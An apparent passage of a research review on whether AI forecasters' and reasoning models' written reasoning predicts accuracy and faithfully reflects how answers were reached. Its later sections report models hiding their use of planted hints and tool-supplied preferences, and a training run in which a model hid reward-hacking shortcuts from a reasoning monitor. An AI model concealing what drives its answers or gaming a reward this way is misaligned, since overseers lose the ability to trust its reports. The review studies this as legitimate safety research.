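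The effect probably also depends on the model. Kim and colleagues inserted doubt into the reasoning of base models that rarely expressed any, so a single "Wait" could add something new. Another "Wait" may add little to a reasoning model that already writes the word dozens of times. In two of the studies, Llama models became less accurate. Llama 3.1-8B did worse with the reconsideration cue, and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 62% to 25% accuracy when it avoided Ozaki and colleagues' phrases.

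The task also matters. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained some models to prefer deliberate answers and others to prefer intuitive ones, after adjusting the training answers so that both kinds were about the same length. The deliberate models expressed more uncertainty and did better on arithmetic and symbolic problems. The intuitive models gave more definite answers and did better on commonsense questions. The two styles differed in more than doubt, but the result makes it unlikely that more doubt is better for every task.

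None of these studies completely isolates the effect of doubt. A better test would take right and wrong partial solutions from the same model and add a phrase of doubt, a neutral phrase of the same length, or nothing. Comparing how often wrong partial solutions lead to right answers, and right ones to wrong answers, under each condition would show whether the doubt itself helps.

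## AI forecasters scored on real events

The experiments that added or removed doubt used problems with known answers. AI models also forecast elections, prices and football matches, and researchers can score those forecasts the same way they score people's. Many models write an explanation with each probability, so this work is the closest AI counterpart to the tournament studies.

### AI models, superforecasters and markets

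The main comparison comes from ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and superforecasters on questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current news and combines forecasts from several models. The institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected parity for late 2026.

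"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were as accurate as superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%, so those systems may well be slightly less accurate than superforecasters.

The human forecasts are also old, since superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The institute extrapolates from that round. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

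The result also depends on the type of question. ForecastBench generates some questions from data series, such as whether an interest rate will rise within a week, and takes others, called market questions, from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better) in April 2026. By July, Cassi's system ranked above them on those questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published by Astral Codex Ten that month, extended an older trend and put the best AI systems at about 31 points and the top professional forecasters at 36, with parity about six months away. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore rough parity, though the top human forecasters may still be a little ahead.

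Neither group clearly beats the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on market questions, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had scored by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

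An AI forecast that mostly copies a good market price will be accurate even if the reasoning in its explanation is poor.

### Judging the reasoning in Prophet Arena

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) examined models' reasoning as well as their probabilities. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes events from the prediction market Kalshi and gives every model the same news sources and market prices. Each model then writes a short rationale and a probability for every possible outcome. The results cover 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sports.

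GPT-5 had the best average Brier score, 0.184. The market price scored 0.187, and each figure has a margin of error of 0.006, so the two were effectively tied.

The researchers asked models to write out their reasoning in more detail for a smaller set of 100 events. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored this reasoning from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The last two in the table have close counterparts in research on human forecasters. "Fit" measures how well the reasoning leads to the stated probability. It resembles the match between words and number, which had the largest positive weight in the sixty-pattern study. "Uncertainty" measures whether the model recognises doubts and counterarguments.

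| Model | Sources | Evidence | Synthesis | Fit | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.69 | 3.66 | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.94 | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 3.47 | 2.93 | 3.39 | 3.75 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.19 | 3.67 | 3.74 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.88 | 2.29 | 2.37 | 2.87 | 0.219 |

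GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted evidence equally well, but GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher on synthesis, which means combining the evidence into a coherent case. It also scored 0.30 points higher on fit and 0.20 higher on uncertainty. Yang and colleagues conclude that better AI forecasters differ from worse ones mainly in synthesis and fit.

Their fuller results make this less convincing. When they set GPT-5's reasoning effort to the minimum, its synthesis score fell from 4.14 to 3.26, close to Gemini's 3.19, but its Brier score only rose from 0.184 to 0.188, which is within the margin of error. So a model can lose almost all of that 0.95-point lead in synthesis with little or no loss of accuracy.

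The scores separate strong models from weak ones. Across the 11 models with published reasoning scores, the rank correlation with accuracy works out to about 0.92 for synthesis, 0.80 for uncertainty and 0.75 for fit. But strong models tend to do everything better, and three of the 11 are versions of GPT-5, so we can't tell from these figures which dimension matters.

Yang and colleagues don't report whether a model's forecasts were better when its rationales scored higher. Someone reading a single AI forecast needs that result and, as with human forecasters, can't get it from a comparison of averages.

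### How far the judge can be trusted

To check the judge's scores, people scored 170 of the same pieces of reasoning without seeing those scores or the models' names. The human scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the dimension, and more than 94% were within one point.

Most scores lie in a narrow range, so small differences between the human and AI scores are weak evidence of agreement. If people gave half of the rationales a 3 and the other half a 4, a judge that always answered 4 would be off by only 0.5 on average and never by more than a point, yet it couldn't tell good reasoning from bad. A correlation between the human and AI scores would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

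The prompt for detailed reasoning also made little difference to the forecasts. Brier scores improved for some models and worsened for others, and the average over 12 models worsened by 0.0006. Yang and colleagues suggest that the prompt mainly produced a structured summary. If so, the judge may have scored how well each model could explain a forecast rather than the thinking that led to it.

One football match shows how little the style of a rationale can reveal. Before Real Madrid played Al Hilal in June 2025, the market put Madrid's chance of winning at about 74% and the chance of a draw at about 15%. GPT-4o raised the estimate for a draw to 20%, with a rationale that cited Madrid's strength, uncertain line-up and new coach. Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it to 13%, with a rationale that cited the same two problems but concluded that Madrid's advantages "significantly outweighed" them.

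Both rationales give considerations on each side, so they might score about equally on a measure of dialectical complexity. But the two forecasts differed from the market in opposite directions. The match ended in a draw. Averaged over the three possible results, GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.38 and Gemini's was 0.46. A single match can't show which model estimated the odds better.

### Telling models to forecast like superforecasters

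Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether models forecast better when told to adopt superforecasters' habits. They used 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers included Tetlock and Mellers, who led the Good Judgment Project.

Four models answered every question with 38 different prompts. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and most of the others added one instruction. The table shows how some of these instructions changed the Brier score compared with the control. Negative numbers are improvements.

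| Instruction | Change, main analysis | Change, simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| List reasons for and against | −0.009 | −0.014 |
| Imagine that it happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Combine several comparison classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
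| Act as a highly accurate superforecaster | −0.001 | −0.006 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Break the question into parts and estimate each | +0.008 | +0.004 |
| Write a dialogue between a believer and a doubter | +0.009 | +0.004 |
| Update a prior with each new piece of information | +0.030 | +0.025 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them and pick one | +0.033 | +0.028 |

Of the 37 prompts, the two about past frequencies improved scores the most. The models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so an improvement of 0.014 is about 6%. Among the prompts to argue both sides, listing reasons improved scores slightly, while writing a dialogue made them slightly worse.

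In the main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and between models, no prompt improved accuracy significantly. That analysis appears to correct for multiple tests twice. For the prompt about 100 similar cases, the p-value is about 0.01 with no correction, 0.13 with one, and 0.77 in the final column. The result is inconclusive even with one correction, but 0.77 understates the evidence.

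In the simpler analysis, both frequency prompts and a prompt to identify a general principle before answering did significantly better than the control. But that analysis overstates the evidence because it treats about 390 forecasts as independent when they concern only 100 events. Prompts about base rates may help a little, and the study gives no good evidence that arguing both sides helps.

The harm from the last two prompts in the table is much clearer because it was significant in both analyses. The harm from the prompt about updating a prior is surprising, since that prompt also begins with historical data and good human forecasters update often. The researchers suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating but couldn't do it properly. The models also had no access to news, so any "new" information had to come from memory. Treating each remembered detail as fresh evidence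 could push a forecast too far, and this prompt did produce the most extreme forecasts, averaging 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the control.

The warning about overconfidence hardly changed how extreme the forecasts were. A model can respond to such a warning by writing more cautiously and still give much the same number.

Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more promising prompts and tested them on the same questions, adding two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A prompt with all the successful human habits improved the Brier score by 0.009, which was not significant. Combining the two frequency prompts improved it by only 0.004, less than either had alone. A prompt written by superforecasters to get the odds under several related conditions made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023.

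These results don't show that base rates are unimportant to AI forecasters. A person in a tournament can look up how often something has happened, while these models could only recall a frequency or make one up. The study also didn't analyse what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether they followed the instructions or whether answers that cited a base rate were more accurate.

### Training a model on outcomes

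A developer can also reward a model for accurate forecasts and see which habits it develops without instructions. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning*, did this with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each question was whether an index of supply disruption for a country or product would jump by more than one standard deviation in the next month. They trained the model on 4,972 questions with a proper scoring rule as the reward, then tested it on 452 later ones.

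The model's Brier score improved from 0.143 to 0.079. Another language model checked its reasoning traces for six habits. The share of traces that referred to a base rate rose from 9% to 50%, and the share that revised an intermediate estimate rose from 33% to 100%. The share that connected the news to the outcome rose only from 67% to 70%.

Base rates mattered for accuracy on this task. Always forecasting the historical rate of 14.9% would have scored 0.095, enough to achieve about three-quarters of the improvement. GPT-5 also did worse than that constant forecast, scoring 0.120. The original model probably overestimated the chance of rare events, and much of what it learned may have been to lower its estimates.

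However, a model can mention a base rate without relying on it. In one trace, the trained model assumed that the latest upward trend would continue and calculated a 35% chance of a jump. It then calculated that if changes averaged zero, the chance would be about 16%, close to the historical rate. Its final answer was 30%, much nearer to the trend-based estimate. The untrained model had answered 20% without any such calculation.

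Turtel and colleagues compare the model before and after training, but training changed many things at once. Their data could support a more useful comparison within the trained model's forecasts, since a base rate appears in only half of its traces. If those forecasts were more accurate than the other half, the presence of a base rate would help a reader judge the forecast in a single trace. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

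### Evidence about correct and incorrect forecasts

In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) compare individual forecasts by their evidence rather than their style. They gave six models questions about past events and access only to articles published before a chosen date. They excluded questions whose answers a model might have learned in training, which left 525 model-question pairs.

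After each event, an AI system collected articles that helped explain the outcome. The researchers calculated what share of a forecast's sources appeared in that collection, a measure they call source precision. When models only searched for articles, source precision averaged 63.7% for correct forecasts and 61.5% for incorrect ones. It averaged 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for incorrect ones when models also had to draw a graph of causes and effects.

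The larger gap looks promising, though part of it may come from how it was measured. The system had access to the outcome when it selected the articles. A forecaster who expected a ceasefire would cite reports of negotiations, but if the fighting went on, an explanation of why might not mention those reports. The sources would then look irrelevant because the forecast was wrong, even if citing them was sensible at the time.

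The comparison also pools models of different ability. With the graph, Gemini 3 Pro was correct 73% of the time with a source precision of 67%, while GPT-4o was correct 55% of the time with a precision of 56%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's incorrect forecasts sometimes had better sources than its correct ones. Nobody can calculate source precision until the outcome is known, so it can't help a reader decide whether to trust a forecast.

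The graph itself didn't improve accuracy, although it made the reasoning look more thorough. The models were correct 64.4% of the time with the graph and 68.8% with search alone.

### Reasoning that only confirms the first guess

Another measure comes closer to the idea of weighing both sides. A forecaster who considers evidence fairly shouldn't be able to predict which way it will move the forecast. Someone who starts at 80% and expects to end at 90% should already have said 90%. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test. A separate model estimates, from the text, how likely the forecaster thinks the event is at the beginning and end of the reasoning. The researchers then fit a line across many questions:

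Change in belief = constant + M × starting belief

The Martingale Score, M, should be about zero. If M is 0.2, reasoning that starts at 80% moves up by 12 points more, on average, than reasoning that starts at 20%, because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. A positive score means models tend to become more confident in their initial beliefs.

He and colleagues found positive scores across many models and prompts, and forecasting was one of the areas where the tendency was strongest. Higher scores went with worse Brier scores, which fits the idea behind dialectical complexity that one-sided reasoning leads to overconfidence. The score also has the advantage of measuring whether counterarguments change the forecast, so adding a "however" without changing the forecast doesn't lower it.

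But M describes a whole set of forecasts, so readers can't use it to identify which ones to distrust. In any one trace, a move from 80% to 90% may be a fair response to strong evidence.

### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have scored individual AI forecasts for hedging, dialectical complexity or comparison classes and then related those scores to accuracy. Researchers could use the design of the human studies. They would need a model's probabilities and explanations for many events that happened after its training data ended. They would also need its reasoning traces, since hedges may work differently there than in explanations.

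Researchers would also need several forecasts from the same model on each question, to rule out differences in difficulty. But repeating one question isn't enough. If a model gives 60%, 70% and 80% in three attempts, the 80% forecast scores best if the event happens and the 60% forecast scores best if it doesn't, however poor the reasoning. Researchers would need many questions to see whether attempts that cite a base rate tend to score better than attempts that don't.

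If forecasts were independent, a study would need about 220 of them to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, the sixty-pattern composite's result for single human forecasts. It would need about 2,200 to detect 0.06, the figure for the older text tools. Forecasts on the same question share an outcome, so a study would need more than these numbers, and adding questions would help more than adding attempts at the same questions.

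A model's instructions can also shape the language of its explanations. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for testing and training AI forecasters, tells them to set out the main factors for and against each outcome and to consider what would make the forecast wrong. It also tells them not to answer "uncertain" but to express doubt through the probability. If every explanation follows such instructions, they will all weigh both sides and contain few hedges, so there will be little variation in these features to compare with accuracy.

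Published papers don't always give enough detail to rule this out. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found missing details, including descriptions of the software and instructions used with the model.

Researchers should also hide the probability from the scorer when scoring the text, which Karvetski, Huang and colleagues did not do, and then test whether the text adds information beyond the probability. If an AI forecaster was given a market price, the analysis should account for that too.

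Much of the data needed for a test may already exist. Prophet Arena stores a rationale with every forecast but uses only the probabilities to measure accuracy. Most of its events are in sports, and its models are given market prices, so a test on those records would show more about how models explain their disagreements with the market than about how they forecast without market prices.

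## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

One trace in the supply-chain study included a calculation close to the historical base rate, about 16%, but ended in a forecast of 30%. A reader can see that the model worked out the lower figure but not how much it influenced the forecast. To judge that, the reader would need to know the trace's faithfulness, or how accurately it reports what produced the answer.

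Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out three requirements for faithful reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. The written steps must matter, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning, which excludes a good argument for a choice the model made on other grounds. The text must also include every important cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation. They prefer correct reasoning but don't strictly require it, because a model can faithfully report a mistake.

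Researchers who traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined ordinary calculation with stored patterns, such as one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When they asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was that it added digit by digit and carried. That method gives the right sum, but the explanation left out the stored patterns.

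### How an unfaithful text can still predict accuracy

A feature of a text can correlate with accuracy even if it played no part in producing the answer. Suppose there are equally many well-informed and poorly informed forecasters, and that the well-informed ones mention a past frequency in 60% of their rationales and the poorly informed ones in 20%. Suppose also that all of them choose their probability by instinct and add the frequency afterwards. A rationale that mentions a frequency would still come from a well-informed forecaster 75% of the time, because 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75.

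A "perhaps" in an AI's reasoning trace can be a useful warning even if it had no effect on the answer. A faithful trace doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since the reasoning it records may be bad.

Written reasoning can help readers estimate how often answers like this one are right even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer, as long as the correlation between language and accuracy holds for that model and those kinds of questions. But readers who want to correct the reasoning need it to be faithful. For example, a reader might lower a forecast because the model cites a base rate from the wrong set of past cases. If the model never used that base rate, the adjustment has no basis.

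### What people report about their own thinking

Human explanations have the same weakness. In a classic study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977), shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

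Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot directly observe what caused their judgments, and instead name a cause that seems plausible. If that cause happens to be the real one, their report is correct even though they did not observe their own thinking.

Because of this problem, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues measured the use of comparison classes from the text rather than relying on forecasters' own reports of their methods. In the final season of ACE, forecasters also ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Across 1,048 forecasters, the two measures correlated at only 0.29, meaning they shared about 8% of their variation. The text measure correlated with accuracy at 0.33 and the tick-box at 0.15, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

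This doesn't show that the rationales were faithful, or even that the tick-boxes were wrong, since a forecaster could have thought about past cases without mentioning them. The text measure also rises with length, and people who write more tend to be more accurate, so part of its advantage may reflect effort, which ticking a box doesn't require. About half of these forecasters were in groups judged partly or wholly on process, so they had some reason to present themselves as following the checklist.

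Still, people's written explanations of their forecasts indicated their skill better than their reports about their method did. This is a reason to measure an AI's text rather than ask the model whether it considered base rates.

### Planting a hint in the question

With an AI model, researchers can change one thing in the question and see whether the reasoning mentions it. In an early test of this kind, in 2023, Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the answer's position and gave other reasons for their choices.

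Later tests used written hints and models trained to reason. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. Young counted a model as influenced if it switched to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace contained an acknowledgment that the model had relied on the hint.

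The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was 69.7% overall. It varied little with a model's size but a lot with the hint. The table also shows the rates from a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to three AI judges.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords first |
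|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer taken from a stolen key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor hint. The keyword search counts any trace that mentions the professor, even if the trace then gives unrelated reasons for the answer, whereas Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Most traces mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

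These results don't show that models became more open about using hints between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was different, and the model may have changed between the tests.

The lowest rates may also be too low, because a model can switch answers for reasons unrelated to the hint and then have nothing to acknowledge. Young also moved the target answer to the first position, and only 186 answers switched to it. If about that many would have switched without the hint, they could account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the table's first row.

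Models may be especially unlikely to mention hints that help them. Young cites an earlier study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, a correct answer with a convincing trace may depend heavily on something the trace leaves out.

### Influences that arrive through a tool

AI forecasters often look up news and prices, so the information that shapes their answers may not be in the user's question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether where information appears affects what reasoning traces disclose. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, as either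 a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

Their standard was stricter than a mention, because the trace had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference without stating this:

Silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose traces state the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those include a stated decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without stating a decision.

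All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool than through a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points for any model.

Chance may explain some of the gap. Each preference had two sides, so a model that ignored the information could still land on the user's side by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information. But if models pay less attention to tool results, more of the remaining matches would be coincidences, and the traces would not mention a decision to side with the user because the model never made one.

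The gap also affected GPT-5.6-Luna when it was used as a monitor to look for tailored answers. Access to the trace clearly helped it when the preference was in the user's message, but not when the preference came through a tool. The study didn't involve forecasting, but a forecasting model could similarly copy a market price it had looked up and then give its own reasons for the number.

### Whether leaving something out makes a trace false

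Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete traces as false. A model combines many influences at once, and a short text can't list them all. So a trace that omits the hint may still describe much of what produced the answer.

The researchers first had models answer the same question many times. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one trace mentioned it rose steadily with more attempts, reaching nearly 90% after 16 for Gemma 3 4B. Two other small models stayed below 50%. The researchers take this rise as a sign that the models could report the hint but often left it out. However, if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would still produce at least one mention 89% of the time. Someone reading a single trace would usually miss the hint.

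Their second argument is stronger. They separated the effect of the hint into two parts by mixing questions and traces from different runs:

Direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original trace) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

Indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, new trace) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original trace)

The model wrote the new trace after seeing the hint, but the trace doesn't mention the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. If adding the hint alone raises that probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If substituting the new trace alone raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 percentage points.

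With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The traces therefore influenced the answers, rather than just being added after the model had settled on one.

But a trace can affect the answer and still mislead a reader. The hint might lead the model to write a one-sided argument without mentioning the hint, and that argument might then push the model towards the hinted answer. The argument would be a real cause of the answer, but a reader wouldn't know why the model had argued for that side. The missing hint may be the most important fact for judging whether to trust the answer.

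### When training penalises what a model writes

The models discussed so far had no particular reason to hide anything, but training can give them one. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

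Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't feed into any released model. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words related to hacking, fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

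If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't discuss would have risen from roughly 11 to 46, while the number it discussed would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Counting suspicious words would have misleadingly shown a 61% improvement even though the problem got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. However, this result comes from a single small run, and the 26% figure is only a proxy for the number of shortcuts. Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which models rewarded for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating.

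### Rewarding a model for sounding careful

Google's run penalised words about bad behaviour. Rewarding words associated with good reasoning, such as "let me check that" or "historically", would instead push a model to include them, but with much the same weakness. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for including a phrase about checking, and that actually checking raises its accuracy from 70% to 75%. Including the phrase would add 0.1 points to its average score whether or not it checked, while checking would add only 0.05.

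| What the model does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Neither checks nor writes the phrase | 0.70 |
| Writes the phrase without checking | 0.80 |
| Writes the phrase and checks | 0.85 |

Checking is worth 0.05 with or without the bonus, so the bonus rewards the phrase but adds no incentive to check. If checking also brought a penalty, such as one for long answers, the model might write the phrase without checking. After such training, the phrase would appear in nearly every trace and would no longer help a reader tell careful answers from careless ones. Similarly, the ACE forecasters judged on process wrote much longer rationales but gained little or no accuracy.

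The example assumes that the phrase has no effect on what the model does next, which isn't always true. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, inserting a sentence of doubt turned some failed solutions into correct ones. Rewarding such phrases might therefore improve some answers, but developers would need to measure whether the answers were more accurate, because traces can sound more careful even when the answers are no better.

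Rewarding only correct answers avoids this pressure, but it doesn't make traces faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time. A model could reach about 75% accuracy by copying the hints, and accuracy under ordinary training levelled off near that figure, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy alone whether a model had done the arithmetic. Several changes to the training process made the traces more faithful, though with most of them accuracy still levelled off near 75%.

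### Steps the answer depends on

Some of these worries are weaker when a model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. A model can do only so much calculation before it produces each word, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. To multiply 47 by 86, it might write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 4,042. If it needs those steps, it can't replace them with an explanation that merely sounds good and still get the right answer. It could do so in an explanation written afterwards, because the answer would already be fixed.

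Some evidence supports this. Zaman and Srivastava replaced traces that didn't mention the hint with three dots. In many of their tests, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those answers had depended on the text. When the hint gave the answer outright in metadata, the larger models' answers hardly ever changed, with one exception. This is consistent with a trace mattering mainly when the model still has to work out the answer.

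Traces also disclose more than final answers do. Using a keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Final answers would leave out more anyway because they are shorter, and mentioning the hint does not mean admitting that it influenced the answer. But someone who reads only the final answer misses information that the trace often contains.

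The reply works best for calculations. Even when a model needs intermediate steps, its hedges may not reflect its uncertainty, since deleting "perhaps" from the multiplication above wouldn't change the result. The visible steps may also differ from the ones the model used. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment.

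Forecasting may also need fewer written steps than mathematics. In Prophet Arena, GPT-5's Brier score barely changed when the researchers set its reasoning effort to the minimum. The models could rely on market prices, so other forecasting tasks may need more reasoning. But where a model can forecast nearly as well with very little reasoning, a long trace is weaker evidence of how it chose the probability.

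New model designs could weaken the reply further. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it operate outside the usual sequential reasoning. A model that can do more work internally has to write down fewer intermediate steps.

Researchers can test directly whether a forecast depends on a written base rate, for example by changing "two of the last ten years" to "six of the last ten years" in a trace and having the model continue from there. If the forecast hardly moves, the model probably wasn't relying on the base rate. A large change would be harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues warn that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, and the model may react to the unusual text rather than to the number.

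## Why a pattern across people may reverse within one model

On Good Judgment Open, forecasters who hedged more were more accurate. On exam questions, AI reasoning traces with more hedging were more often wrong. The findings are compatible because the first compares people and the second compares answers from the same model. Even among people, those who hedge more can be more accurate overall, while each person is more often wrong on the answers they hedge more.

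### Two forecasters who hedge

Suppose a careful forecaster and a careless one each answer the same 100 questions and hedge on some of them. The numbers are invented.

| | Hedged answers | Right when hedging | Unhedged answers | Right when not hedging | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful forecaster | 60 | 42 (70%) | 40 | 36 (90%) | 78% |
| Careless forecaster | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 52 (65%) | 62% |
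| Both together | 80 | 52 (65%) | 120 | 88 (73%) | 70% |

The careful forecaster hedges three times as often as the careless one and is right more often. But both are less accurate when they hedge, by 20 percentage points for the careful one and 15 for the careless one. A reader choosing between the two should therefore pick the one who hedges more, but once they know which forecaster gave an answer, they should trust it less if it contains a hedge.

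This can happen because the careful forecaster knows more and notices more of the doubtful cases. Even their hedged answers are slightly better than the careless forecaster's unhedged ones (70% against 65%), so a "perhaps" is hard to interpret without knowing who wrote it.

Psychologists distinguish between-person correlations, which are calculated across people's averages, from within-person correlations, which are calculated across one person's results. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* illustrates the difference with typing. Some people type both quickly and accurately, so fast typists may make fewer errors than slow ones, but each person makes more errors when typing faster than usual.

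Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, warn that researchers often assume a pattern across people also holds within each person. Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend reverses after the data are split into groups. People are bad at spotting such reversals. In experiments that Kievit and colleagues describe, a fictional university admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, although each of its two schools admitted a larger share of women. Participants could see that more women had applied to the more selective school, but still concluded that the university discriminated against women.

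### Mixing the two comparisons

If a researcher puts all 200 answers from the example together, hedged answers are about 8 points less accurate than unhedged ones. This gap is a mixture of the two comparisons:

Pooled gap = s × between-person slope + (1 − s) × within-person gap

Here s is the share of the variation in hedging that lies between people, which is one-sixth in the example. The forecaster who hedges 40 percentage points more often is 16 points more accurate, which gives a slope of 40 points for going from never hedging to always hedging. The average within-person gap, weighted by how much each forecaster's hedging varies, is −18 points. The pooled gap is therefore 40 × 1/6 − 18 × 5/6, or about −8.3 points.

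The pattern across both forecasters can reverse even if each one's accuracy with and without a hedge stays the same. If the careful forecaster hedged on 95 questions and the careless one on five, hedged answers would be right 69% of the time and unhedged ones 66%.

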